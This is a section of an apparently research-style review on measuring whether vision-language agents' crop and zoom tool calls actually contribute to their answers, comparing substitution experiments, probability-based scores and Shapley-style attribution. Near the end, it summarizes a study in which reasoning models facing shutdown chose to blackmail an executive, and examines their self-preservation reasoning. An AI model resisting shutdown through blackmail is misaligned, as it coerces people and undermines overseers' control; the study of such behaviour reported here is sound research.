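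The prompt may also explain part of this gap. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost 26 points on V* when its prompt described the crop tool but forbade calls. An agent that has just been told it can't make any more calls is in a similar position. That could account for the whole 11-point difference between Qwen3-VL-8B's forced answers and its score without the tool. It is less likely to account for Mini-o3's 46-point difference, though nobody has measured how much such a prompt lowers Mini-o3's score.

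### No substitute is neutral

The damage also depends on what the substitute looks like. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with noise and with solid black images. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme changed by less than 3 points with either. The other three gave very different results on V*:

| Substitute | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 23.6% | 30.4% | 38.2% |
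| Noise | 20.4% | 28.8% | 48.7% |
| Black image | 13.6% | 61.8% | 53.9% |

Some of these differences are due to chance. In two further runs with random crops, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 46.1% and 42.9%, so its result with noise isn't far from what random crops can produce. But Qwen3-VL-8B never scored above 36.1% in three runs with random crops, so its 61.8% with black images is a clear improvement.

A black image is easy to recognise as a fault. When Qwen3-VL-8B received one for the glove question, it apologised for a technical problem, returned to the original photograph and answered correctly. A random crop looks like the result of a call that selected the wrong area, so the natural response is to crop again. Mini-o3 kept trying with both black images and random crops, and did worst with black images.

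Each substitute therefore makes a slightly different comparison. A random crop looks like a real return, but it may contain useful surroundings or even the target. Noise and black images contain no evidence about the photograph, but an agent may behave oddly if it never saw such images in training. The choice of substitute doesn't matter much when a model's score hardly changes with any of the three, as with DeepEyes. But if the scores differ by 30 points between substitutes, no single substitute is enough to measure how much the real crop contributed.

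Chen and colleagues used black images to test nine larger models, including commercial ones, on their VisualNeedle questions and on two older test sets. Here are four of the nine:

| Model | VisualNeedle, black → real | V*, black → real | HR-Bench, black → real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% → 56.0% | 84.3% → 97.4% | 71.0% → 88.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% → 48.0% | 87.4% → 96.9% | 84.0% → 86.0% |
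| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% → 31.2% | 75.9% → 97.4% | 64.5% → 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6.7% → 22.1% | 80.6% → 93.7% | 38.5% → 90.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on VisualNeedle is strong evidence that it read the crops. Guessing rarely works on these questions, and the model scored only 16.3% without the tool. A black image can't show the title of a book on a distant shelf, so the model's 44-point advantage with real crops over black ones must come mostly from what the crops showed.

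All nine models scored between 76% and 87% on V* with black crops. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can largely solve older test sets like this one without relying on the returned images. That is true of most V* questions, but the real crops raised scores by 5 to 21 points and reduced GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers from 24% to under 3%.

On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% with the photograph and black crops, but 47.5% with only the question. Kimi K2.5 and a large version of Qwen3-VL also did better without the photograph. Losing the crops can't explain this by itself, because the models still had the full picture. Retry loops or refusals to answer might explain it. On V*, the same three models scored over 80% with black crops, so their reaction to a failed tool varies between test sets.

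### Training without the images

When an agent does just as well without its crops, the crops can't be the source of its score. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* argues that most of the gain usually credited to the returned image comes from the text of the call. Shao and colleagues call this text a scaffold. In it, the agent names a tool, says what it is looking for and writes down where to look, all before any image comes back.

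Their method, TextCall, changes the training as well as the test. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 65,000 traces from DeepEyesV2's training data. They trained one copy of the model on the traces with their returned images. They trained the other on the same traces, changed only by replacing every returned image with a short text saying that the image output had been skipped. They then tested each copy under the same conditions it was trained in.

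Training a model without ever returning a crop avoids a problem with every experiment that swaps images only at test time. Mini-o3 always received real crops in training, so its collapse partly reflects the unfamiliar input. A model that has never received a crop has not learned to keep requesting one when it doesn't arrive.

The table compares the two trained copies on six test sets. It also includes the original model, which had no extra training and answered without a tool.

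| Test set | Trained with images | Trained with placeholders | Original model, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 78.5% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.4% | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| MMStar (general questions) | 61.3% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| CV-Bench 2D (position and counting) | 73.4% | 72.3% | 75.5% |
| CV-Bench 3D (depth and distance) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 84.8% |
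| Average | 69.8% | 71.2% | 73.9% |

The copy trained with placeholders scored 1.39 points higher on average, and 4.2 points higher in a smaller comparison with 9,500 examples. So the returned images were not necessary to reach the accuracy that this kind of training produced. The placeholder copy was also faster on V*, taking 2.9 seconds per question instead of 4.1, mainly because it had no extra images to process.

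But that accuracy was lower than the original model's when it answered directly. The original beat the copy trained with images on all six test sets and the copy trained with placeholders on five. The trained copies did do better than the original model working in the agent format, which averaged only 60.8%. So on these six sets, training mostly repaired the damage done by the format. If zooming adds nothing to a direct answer, the experiment can't show whether the benefit of zooming comes from text or pixels.

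CharXiv, one of the additional test sets, supports Shao and colleagues better. The original model correctly answered 22.0% of its questions about scientific charts, while the copy trained with images scored 39.8% and the one trained with placeholders scored 41.9%. Training therefore improved accuracy on this set even without returned images.

Even this gain may come from training rather than from the text the model writes before the placeholder. In the training data, the text after each placeholder came from traces in which the agent had received the image. To reproduce that text, the model had to learn to state from the full picture what a closer view had revealed. Wei and colleagues trained a model in a similar way, using answers that came from crops, and it became better at reading fine detail in one look. The same leak that spoils experiments on finished traces may have helped the model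 learn here.

### Tests of the scaffold

Shao and colleagues also tried to measure how much information the scaffold contains. They took 1,000 of the training traces and extracted the agent's first piece of reasoning and its cropping code, leaving out everything that followed. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then tried to answer the questions from different combinations of material:

| Material | Correct |
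|---|---|
| Question only | 51.2% |
| Question and image | 73.5% |
| Question and scaffold, no image | 73.1% |
| Question, image and scaffold | 79.4% |

The scaffold did as well as the image, but that image was the original picture, not the crop that the tool had returned. No condition included a crop, so the test doesn't show whether one would have added anything.

The scaffold may also do well because the agent wrote it after seeing the picture, so its text can reveal the answer. If the agent wrote that it would zoom in on the rider in the white helmet, another model could answer a question about the helmet's colour without any image. Shao and colleagues found the answer word for word in the cropping code in only 5 of the 1,000 traces, but their check didn't cover the reasoning, where a description of the target is more likely to appear.

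In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold from the training data. They trained four models on the same 9,500 questions, all with placeholders for the images.

| Text kept in the training data | V* | HR-Bench 4K | CV-Bench 2D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cropping code | 77.0% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning only | 67.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 66.3% |
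| Cropping code only | 64.9% | 65.5% | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Neither | 79.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 71.6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that both parts contribute, with the reasoning explaining what to look for and the code specifying where. The last row doesn't fit that account. If each part carried useful information, removing both should do the most harm, but the model that learned to make empty calls came within 1.5 points of the full version and beat it on V* and HR-Bench 4K.

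According to Shao and colleagues, the model with empty calls fell back on the original model's ability to answer directly. That is plausible, but the same may be true of the model with the full scaffold. If so, half a scaffold might do harm because it leaves the model with incoherent habits, such as cropping for no stated reason and getting nothing back.

Another of their experiments suggests that the coordinates don't guide where the model looks. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.3% on four test sets after they trained it on about 3,300 examples with correct coordinates in the reasoning. A version trained with the coordinates shuffled between examples averaged 78.6%, and a version with no coordinates averaged 77.9%.

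Shao and colleagues suggest that naming a region helps even when the numbers are wrong, but in this experiment leaving the numbers out also made little difference. These models answered without making calls, so coordinates could still help an agent that writes them during a test.

The main comparison used one original model, one set of training traces and one random seed. A half-point difference on V* is a single question, and another seed could change which of the two trained copies scores higher. Shao and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also continued training both copies with reinforcement learning, which changed how often each called the tool.

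The scaffold hypothesis also has a limit, because the agent writes its first call after seeing only the original picture, at whatever size the software passed it on. By the data-processing inequality, the text of that call can't contain more information about the picture than the first look did. The text may help the model use what it has already seen, much as enlarging a blurry crop can. But if the letters on the van's plate were 2.5 pixels high at first look, describing where to zoom won't recover the plate number.

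The test sets in the main comparison are poorly suited to finding that limit, because models can answer most V* questions without any crop. Shao and colleagues restrict their claim to such tests and call for tasks that cannot be solved without the returned pixels. The VisualNeedle questions, published a few months earlier, meet this requirement. A model trained with placeholders should do badly on them, because the text of its calls would have to supply details the model has never seen.

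## How can a single call be tested?

To test a single call, researchers stop the run just before it and compare several ways of continuing from that point. Swapping every crop in a run measures how much the returned images help across a whole test set, but it can't show which call helped. An agent that zooms three times, for example, might have needed only the second zoom. Also, once a swap changes what the agent does next, the calls in the new run soon stop matching those in the original.

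### Freezing the trace

Peng and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Save everything in the model's input just before the call, including the photograph, the question, any earlier crops and the reasoning so far.
2. Ask for the answer at once and record how strongly the model favours the correct option.
3. Return to the saved point, add the agent's actual call and the crop it received, and ask again.
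4. Return to the saved point once more and add the same call with a random patch of the photograph, the same size as the real crop. Repeat with two more patches and average the three results.

A forced-answer probe gives the model the same instruction each time, to answer with only an option letter, based on everything so far. The model writes no further reasoning. The software starts the answer for it and reads the probability of each option letter as the next token. The score is the probability of the correct letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.60, the other letters 0.25 together, and all other tokens 0.15, the score is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71.

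Write h for the saved input, c for the text of the call, o for the real crop, r for a random patch and U for the score. The *decision value* D and the *evidence value* E of the call are

D = U(h, c, o) − U(h)

E = U(h, c, o) − average of U(h, c, r)

D is the gain over answering at once, and E is the gain over receiving irrelevant patches. A call is needed if D is clearly positive, and used if E is clearly positive. The difference, D − E = average of U(h, c, r) − U(h), is what the call would have gained with an irrelevant image.

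The model answers right after the tool returns, so there is no later text to copy from, and the test avoids the leak that spoils experiments on finished traces. The model's earlier text should stay in the input, because if the agent had already written down the plate number from a previous crop, it didn't need to zoom in on the plate again.

### Three worked calls

Suppose the question about the white van offers four plate numbers to choose from. Here are three invented calls, with 0.05 as the smallest gain that counts:

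| Answering at once | Real crop | Random patches | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.01 | Performative |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | Causally useful |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.38 | Redundant |

The performative call and the useful call both raise the score from 0.40 to 0.85, so comparing scores with and without the call doesn't distinguish them. Random patches would have added only 0.02 in the useful call, but in the performative call they would have raised the score almost as much as the real ones, so the pixels of the plate contributed little there. The redundant call has a large evidence value only because irrelevant patches would have lowered the score of an answer that was already correct.

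Peng and colleagues use "performative" more narrowly than this report does, but the difference doesn't change how these three calls are classified. It would change the label for a call with all three scores at 0.97. They would call it waste, but this report calls it performative if the trace reads as though the crop determined the answer.

Peng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 for multiple-choice questions. To choose it, they treated one random patch as the real crop and compared it with the other patches. A random patch should have no evidence value on average, so any such call that passes both tests does so by luck. At this threshold, about 2.5% of these calls passed.

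Free-form answers have no option letters to compare, so Peng and colleagues use the average log-probability per token of the reference answer instead. On this scale, a threshold of 0.05 would let through 16.6% of the lucky cases, so they raised it to 0.44, which requires each token of the reference answer to become about 1.55 times as likely on average.

### How many calls pass

Peng and colleagues first applied the tests to a model trained on Mini-o3's traces but not yet with reinforcement learning. They scored 2,594 of its calls, and the table shows the percentage in each group.

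| | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and used | 11.8 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Needed, not used | 2.1 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Used, not needed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 82.8 | 75.5 | 75.8 |

Ten to 12 of every hundred calls passed both tests, perhaps two of them by luck. At least three-quarters of all calls failed both, so most of the calls that fell short were not near misses on a single test. On V*, most calls changed the score by only a few hundredths in either comparison.

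Some calls made the model's answers worse. Peng and colleagues stopped its V* runs at the first call and had it answer with and without the real crop. It answered 75.4% of questions correctly in both cases, so the helpful and harmful first calls cancelled out. When the runs continued to the end, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

Released agents did better, but a large share of their calls still failed at least one test:

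| Agent | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 87.4% | 83.6% | 82.1% | 84% |
| Thyme | 36.1% | 77.2% | 75.3% | 63% |
| CodeV | 52.4% | 73.7% | 53.9% | 60% |
| PyVision-RL | 54.6% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 58% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 68.1% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 58% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 51.3% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 54% |
| Mini-o3 | 40.7% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 47% |

DeepEyes's high failure rate is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which its accuracy stayed about the same when it was given random crops or no tool. Thyme's low figure on V* is based on very few calls because it rarely zooms.

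A call can fail because it was redundant, because it did harm, or because it helped by less than 0.05, so these percentages don't measure how many calls were performative. Each agent also supplied its own scores, and if an agent is nearly certain of everything, its calls can't raise the score much. To check for this, Peng and colleagues rescored the V* calls with a single model, the one in the first table. The percentages changed, but the seven agents stayed in the same order, except that two neighbours swapped places.

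They also checked whether the scores correspond to changes in the answer. They took 1,835 calls by the seven agents on V*, replaced each real crop with three random patches in turn, and counted how often the chosen option changed:

| Type of call | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| Needed and used | 33.3% |
| Used, not needed | 17.1% |
| Needed, not used | 2.2% |
| Neither | 2.0% |

For calls that were needed but not used, replacing the crop almost never changed the answer, as expected from their low evidence value. But even for useful calls, two-thirds of the replacements left the answer unchanged. Many of these calls made the model more confident in an option it would have chosen anyway. That added confidence may matter little for accuracy on a test set, but it could matter if a user acts on it.

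The choice of substitute also affects the result. When Peng and colleagues used a blurred copy of the real crop instead of random patches, the share of V* calls that counted as used fell from 15.1% to 10.9%. Blurring removes the fine detail needed to read a number plate but keeps layout and colour, which may be enough to tell whether a cart is to the left of a dog. Random patches therefore test whether anything in the crop mattered, while a blurred copy comes closer to testing whether the extra sharpness did.

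### Visual Evidence Gain

Wang and colleagues developed a similar measure a month earlier. They also read the option probabilities at fixed points in the run, but their score is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the correct plate number has a probability of 0.40 and the most likely wrong one has 0.35, the score is 0.05.

Let g_before be the gap before the call, g_real the gap after the real crop, and g_random the gap after a random crop, averaged over three crops. The gain from the real call is g_real − g_before, and the gain from the same call with a random crop is g_random − g_before. *Visual Evidence Gain* (VEG) is the difference between them:

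VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

The pre-call gap cancels out of VEG because both continuations start from the same point. If the real crop raises the gap from 0.05 to 0.75 and a random crop raises it to 0.09, VEG is 0.66. It would still be 0.66 if the gap before the call had been 0.70. VEG is therefore a version of the evidence value on a different scale, and it can't show whether the call was needed.

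The idea comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect by the route it takes. A drug might lower the risk of a stroke partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. The part that passes through blood pressure is the *natural indirect effect*. It is the change in stroke risk when the treatment is held fixed and only the mediator, here blood pressure, is changed to the value it would have had under the other treatment. In this case, the tool call is the treatment and the crop is the mediator. Wang and colleagues hold the call fixed and change the crop.

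The match isn't exact, because a patient who doesn't take the drug still has a blood pressure, whereas an agent that makes no call has no crop. Researchers have to substitute a random crop for the missing one, so VEG depends on which substitute they choose. Wang and colleagues describe VEG as a local estimate of the effect on the model's immediate preference, not on everything it might go on to write.

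They applied it to three agents on V*:

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain with the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Average gain with a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Average VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made with a gap already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |

For DeepEyes, an irrelevant crop produced 0.359 of the 0.412 gain, or 87%. The timing of the probe before the call is a more likely explanation than a benefit from the act of calling. That probe makes DeepEyes answer just after it has written that it will zoom in to check. An answer follows more naturally once the tool has returned something, even an irrelevant crop. The tool also doesn't raise DeepEyes's accuracy on V*, so the calls can't be improving much on a direct answer.

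The decision value has the same weakness, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. It compares the call with an answer that interrupts the model's plan to zoom, and the model might have answered better if it had never planned to zoom. The evidence value and VEG avoid this problem because each compares two scores that are both taken after a tool return.

Qwen3-VL-8B made nearly two-thirds of its calls when it was already sure (a gap above 0.95), and VEG for those calls was about zero. VEG averaged 0.55 on the remaining calls, so the model relied heavily on its crops when it was unsure. Mini-o3's calls became less useful as the run went on. VEG averaged 0.104 for the first call, 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 for all later ones. Harder questions probably account for some of that decline, since an agent that has found the plate has no reason to make a fourth call.

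### Sorting whole runs

Wang and colleagues then used these measurements to sort runs into four groups. They apply the rules in this order:

1. If the agent made no call, the run is "no-call".
2. If the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or no call had a VEG of at least 0.01, the run is "calling without looking".
3. If the agent kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or reached the limit of 12 calls, the run is "looking without planning".
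4. Any other run is "calibrated".

They also split each agent's accuracy gain from the tool among the groups. A group's contribution is its share of runs multiplied by the average difference in accuracy between using the tool and answering directly on its questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated runs made up 20.9% of runs and the tool raised their accuracy by 36.2 points, so they contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points.

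| | DeepEyes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-call | 19.4% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Calling without looking | 72.8% | 58.6% | 70.7% | 34.6% |
| Looking without planning | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Calibrated | 7.9% | 24.1% | 20.9% | 45.0% |
| Total gain from the tool, in points | 0.0 | +4.4 | +6.9 | +5.5 |
| Contribution of calibrated runs | +0.5 | +3.5 | +7.6 | +3.3 |

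Wang and colleagues conclude that a calibrated minority of runs accounts for most of the gain. This is clearest for Qwen3-VL-8B, where about a fifth of the runs produce the whole gain and the other groups have a small combined loss. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, a tenth of its runs contributed 4.4 points of the 5.0-point gain.

The evidence is weaker for Mini-o3. Its calibrated runs made up 45% of the total and contributed 60% of the gain, only slightly more than their share. The result also depends on the threshold. If a gap of 0.80 counts as already sure, 33% of Mini-o3's runs are calibrated and they contribute 2.0 of the 5.5 points, less than half the gain.

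The sorting rules also produce some of the concentration. A run counts as calibrated only if the model starts with less than full confidence in the correct answer and at least one crop raises that confidence. Runs selected this way will tend to end with better answers than the model would give directly. The sorting still shows where the gain is, but it is not independent evidence that the crops caused it.

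The label "calling without looking" is also too broad. It includes every run in which the model was sure from the start, even if the crop would have passed the test for use. This can put a run with a single redundant call in the same group as one in which the agent ignored a picture of a shop window.

### Counting changed answers

A method that takes less compute records only which option the model would choose before and after each call, not the probabilities. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15,782 calls by Qwen3-VL-30B on five test sets. The agent had six tools, which read text, cropped images, outlined objects, estimated depth, detected ordinary-sized objects and detected small objects.

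The calls changed a wrong answer to the right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% left the choice unchanged. In total, the calls fixed roughly 1,860 answers and broke roughly 1,560, a net gain of about one correct answer for every fifty calls.

Some of the broken answers came from faulty tools. In 309 of the sampled calls, the model had the right answer beforehand and the tool's output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (14%), although the AI judge that checked the tool outputs was not very consistent. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model that a detector had not found an object that was plainly in the picture. The model's probability of saying that the object was visible fell to 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a correct report. A broken answer can therefore be a sign that the model used the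 tool's output and trusted it too much.

Flips are a rough version of the decision value. Without a substitute return for comparison, they can't show whether the content of the return mattered, and some of the corrected answers may come from the same interruption effect as DeepEyes's gain. Flips also miss changes in confidence that don't alter the choice, while a tiny change can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied.

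Liu and colleagues point out that a flip count also misses delayed benefits. For example, a first crop that only helps the agent find the right van would count as leaving the answer unchanged. So the 78.3% isn't the share of useless calls, although many of those calls do seem dispensable. The researchers trained a small program on flips from a different set of questions and let it block unpromising calls. The agent then made 1.00 calls per question instead of 2.73, and its average accuracy barely changed (70.8% before, 71.2% after).

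### Rescoring the text that followed

All the measures so far require the correct answer, which nobody has when an agent is working on a new photograph. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) introduces a measure that doesn't need it, called *Visual Feedback Dependency* (VFD). VFD measures how well the returned crop explains the text the model wrote next.

Take the reasoning between the return and the next call or final answer, and call it u, with L tokens. The model's average log-probability for this text, given the earlier input h and a crop v, is

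ℓ(u | h, v) = (1/L) · Σ log P(token k | h, v, earlier tokens of u)

VFD is this value with the real crop minus its average with random crops:

VFD = ℓ(u | h, real crop) − average of ℓ(u | h, random crop)

The model only rescores text already in the trace, using three random crops that don't overlap the real one. If the agent wrote down a number it had just read from the crop, that number would be much less likely after a picture of a shop window, and VFD would be high. If it wrote a description like the one DeepEyes gave of the glove after receiving noise, the text would be about as likely with any picture, and VFD would be near zero.

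Averaging over tokens can hide a real effect. Suppose the agent writes 100 tokens, of which seven spell out the plate number, and the real crop raises the log-probability of each of those seven by 3. VFD is only 7 × 3 / 100 = 0.21. Repeating the number later in the same passage adds almost nothing, because the model can predict it from the first mention.

A high VFD also doesn't mean that the crop affected the answer, let alone improved it. When Pixel Reasoner remarks that a target is missing from a crop but answers from the full photograph, only the remark depends on the crop. A crop could also score high if it led the model to describe the wrong part of a boat and then answer wrongly.

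To validate the measure, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each crop in a set of Qwen3-VL-8B's traces was necessary. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen necessary call had a higher VFD than a randomly chosen redundant one. A measure no better than chance would score 50%.

| Test set | Who judged the calls | Calls judged | Necessary call scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
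| VisualProbe | Gemini 3 Flash | 836 | 76.6% |
| ZoomBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 919 | 63.8% |
| ZoomBench | Humans | 93 | 80.7% |

These figures leave out calls that the judges marked as only possibly redundant. Counting those calls as redundant lowers the results to 74.8%, 60.8% and 72.8%. The human result is encouraging but is based on 93 calls, and the human and AI judgements agreed on only 74% of them.

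The judges and VFD also assess slightly different things. The judges decided whether a careful reader could have seen the detail without the crop, which is close to whether the call was needed. VFD measures whether the model's text depended on the crop, which is closer to whether the call was used. An agent can describe a crop it didn't need or ignore one it needed, so even a perfect measure of use would disagree with the judges on some calls.

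VFD is therefore better for choosing which calls to inspect than for judging any single call. Gemini classified 62% of the lowest-scoring fifth of VisualProbe calls as redundant (using scores from a version of VFD that used noise as the substitute), compared with 29% of all calls. On ZoomBench the difference was much smaller, 19% compared with 14%. Zhao and colleagues call VFD a proxy rather than a direct measure of what a call caused.

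### What each measure requires

| Measure | What it tests | Needs the model's probabilities? | Needs the correct answer? | Extra work per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision value and evidence value | Needed and used | Yes | Yes | 5 scorings |
| Visual Evidence Gain | Used | Yes | Yes | 4 scorings, or 5 with the pre-call gap |
| Forced-answer flips | Roughly, needed | No | Yes | 2 one-letter answers |
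| Visual Feedback Dependency | Whether the next text depended on the return | Yes | No | 4 scorings of that text |

Each scoring takes little compute, because the model processes its input once and generates no text. Peng and colleagues ran their five scorings on about 2,200 calls in every step of a training run, which made each step 24% longer. They used the two values only to set rewards during training, so the finished agent runs without the scorings.

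Access is often the harder problem, because many commercial services don't reveal their models' token probabilities. A developer who runs the crop tool can still stop a run, ask for an answer and change what the tool returns. Adding a third forced answer after a random crop would then give a rough test of use as well as need. The developer can estimate a probability by asking repeatedly and counting the answers, but this takes many repetitions. With 20 answers, an estimate of a true score of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to detect a gain of 0.05. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to 0.025.

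All four measures test one call at a time and leave the rest of the input in place, so they can miss the value of calls that back each other up. The values of separate calls also don't add up to the value of the run. The model writes more reasoning between one return and the next call, which can also raise or lower the score, and that change isn't part of any call's value.

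## Can a call matter even if removing it changes nothing?

If an agent gives the same answer after a researcher removes one of its calls, it is tempting to conclude that the call was performative. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the removal test as a formula:

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

Here τ is the run, e is an event in it, and U is a score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A ΔU of zero is a good reason to think the agent could have done without that one call, but a weaker reason to think the call had no influence. Another call may have supplied the same evidence, the call may have been a check that happened to agree with the agent, or the rerun may have come out the same by luck.

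### Two crops of the same plate

Suppose the agent zooms in on the white van twice and both crops show the plate clearly. The correct number has a probability of 0.4 with neither crop in the input, and 0.9 with either crop or both. (Assume that the agent never writes the number down between calls, since that would be a third copy of the same evidence.) The effect of each crop depends on the comparison:

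| Comparison | First crop | Second crop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove this crop and keep the other | 0 | 0 |
| Add the crops in the order the agent requested them | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average over both possible orders | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing both crops lowers the probability by 0.5, so they can't both be irrelevant, even though both calls look performative in the first row. The second row shows the results of a per-call test that stops the run before each call. The third row gives the Shapley values.

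Philosophers call it overdetermination when an effect has several causes, each of which would have been enough. Each cause fails the "but-for" test because the effect would have happened without it. As *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains, such causes contribute to the effect without being necessary for it.

Preemption is slightly different because the backup is never used. Suppose the agent makes one zoom call, reads the plate and answers. If that crop had missed the plate, the agent would have zoomed again and found it. A researcher who removes the call and lets the agent continue will get the same answer, but from a second call that isn't in the original trace.

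In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if a chain of dependence connects them. This works for preemption. If the crop had vanished just as the agent was about to answer, the agent would have had to guess, so the answer depended on the crop, and the crop was there only because of the call. The call therefore caused the answer, even though the answer would have been the same without it. With two crops, the answer depends on neither, so there is no such chain. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside because he had no firm opinions about them.

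In the 2005 account by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, an event can be a cause if the effect would depend on it under some permitted change to the rest of the situation. With the second crop absent, removing the first lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, so the first crop is a cause, and by the same argument so is the second. Halpern's 2015 revision keeps the other events as they actually were, and counts the two crops together as the cause and each as part of it. In the preemption case, both versions count the first call as a cause, because they hold fixed that the backup call didn't happen, and without either call the agent has to guess.

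In practice, this means taking away the backup before testing the call. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) makes a similar point about neural networks, where redundancy is very common and some backup components show up only after researchers disable the component they back up. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for explaining failed agent runs, cites Halpern and Pearl as its inspiration, but it replaces one step at a time and reruns what follows, which is still a but-for test. If two mistakes would each have ruined the run, it would still fail after correcting either one alone.

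### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average gain from adding a player when players are added in random order. Whichever crop is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each crop's Shapley value is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, use Shapley values to divide credit among the documents behind an AI search engine's answer. They list four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

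- The values add up to the total gain.
- Players that always contribute equally get equal values.
- A player that adds nothing to any combination gets zero.
- If the score is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its two values.

The third condition suggests a stricter standard, under which a crop is irrelevant only if it adds nothing regardless of which other crops are present. Neither crop of the plate is irrelevant by this standard.

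The removal test gets worse as the number of copies grows. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them loses no points, so the removal test gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3. In an experiment that gave every agent an identical copy, the removal test's ranking had no correlation with the Shapley ranking.

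But Shapley values are a poor guide to which calls to pay for. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that they can't reveal redundancy, because two identical models each get half the credit even though either could be removed without loss. Likewise, the second crop's 0.25 doesn't show that the agent already had the plate when it asked for that crop. The values in the order of the run are more useful for deciding which calls are worth their cost.

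Agent runs also make Shapley values harder to calculate. Ten calls have 1,024 possible combinations, and some make no sense. In the call format that Peng and colleagues use, an agent can crop an image produced by an earlier crop, so the second call may have no input without the first.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids impossible combinations by redrawing steps instead of deleting them. Some steps stay as they were, the model chooses the others afresh, and the software records how often the run still ends badly. Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process that failed only if both of the first two steps went wrong. The estimated values for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. They summed to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91.

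Both steps are necessary here, the reverse of the two crops. Shah's total implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either one alone therefore cuts the failure rate by 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4, well over the true total. Testing steps one at a time gives them too much credit when they work only together and too little when one can replace another. Shah's validation used only artificial processes with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for whole tools, and *SkillShapley* (2026) does so for the steps in an agent's written instructions, but neither calculates a value for a single call.

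### Steps that come back

Sometimes the model itself can make up for a removed step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They cut each trace just before every sentence of reasoning in turn and had the model write 100 new continuations from each cut.

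A sentence they had removed often reappeared later in other words. They therefore kept resampling until its content no longer reappeared, and used the number of rounds this took as a measure of the sentence's resilience. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which didn't check for reappearances, had made all types of sentence look about equally important.

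Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. When a strong model works through a logical expression, evaluating each part is a logically necessary step. But if a researcher cuts the trace before one of these steps, the model does the step again and reaches the same answer, so the measured effect is zero. Similarly, an agent that zooms in on a tiny plate may zoom again if a researcher cuts the trace before the zoom and lets the agent continue.

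### Checks that agree

A confirming check raises a different problem. Suppose again that an agent is choosing between an 8 and a B. It is 90% sure of the 8, and a crop always settles the matter. If the agent's confidence is accurate, checking the crop raises its expected accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though the check changes nothing in nine runs out of ten and corrects the answer in the tenth.

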